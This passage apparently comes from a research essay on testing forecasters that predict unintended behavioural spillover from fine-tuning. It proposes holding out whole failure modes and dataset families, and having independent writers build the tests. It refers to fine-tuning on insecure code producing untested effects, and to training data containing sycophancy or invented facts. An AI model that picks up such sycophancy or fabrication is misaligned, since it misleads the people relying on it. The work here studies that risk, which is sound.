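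Developers want spillover forecasts largely because of cases like fine-tuning on insecure code, where training had an effect that nobody had thought to test for. Such cases are the most likely to fall outside the record of past test results used to score a forecaster. A forecaster could still help developers decide which of fifty ordinary datasets to inspect first, but its score doesn't yet justify skipping the tests after training.

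The easiest way to extend the range is to hold out whole behaviours, as Chen and colleagues propose. Researchers could fit the forecaster on fifteen of the sixteen failure modes, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for each mode. The forecaster would probably do considerably worse, because its most useful input is how often the failure mode appeared in earlier runs. Removing that input lowered the AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.655, which gives a rough idea of the drop to expect.

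Families of training datasets can be held out in the same way. The benchmark already keeps all six versions of UltraChat for the test. It could do the same with every dataset that contains sycophancy, and then with every dataset that contains invented facts. A random split is less demanding because it can put the 10% version of a corpus in the training cases and the 25% version in the test.

It would also help if other people wrote the tests after the forecasters had committed to their forecasts. The forecasters then couldn't tune their forecasts to known questions, and the test writers might think of contexts that the benchmark's designers missed. Since a forecast couldn't then specify its test prompts, as otherwise required, it could specify how they will be written. For example, it could say that three people who have read the training data but not the forecasts will each write 100 questions,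 half of them imitating the form of the data, and that a named judge will score the answers by a fixed rule. A forecast of "30% on the ordinary questions and 60% on the imitations" would then have a definite meaning before anyone had written the questions.

The most valuable test cases would be training changes that a developer made for its own reasons. Simulated deployment comes closest to this, but each new release combines many changes, and the 60 comparisons behind its correlation of 0.91 come from only three releases. A developer that trains a model with and without a new dataset, to see whether the dataset improves performance, is already doing the expensive part of a spillover experiment. It could register forecasts before the runs finish, test both models for behaviours it wasn't trying to change, and publish the results later, including those for datasets it decided not to use.
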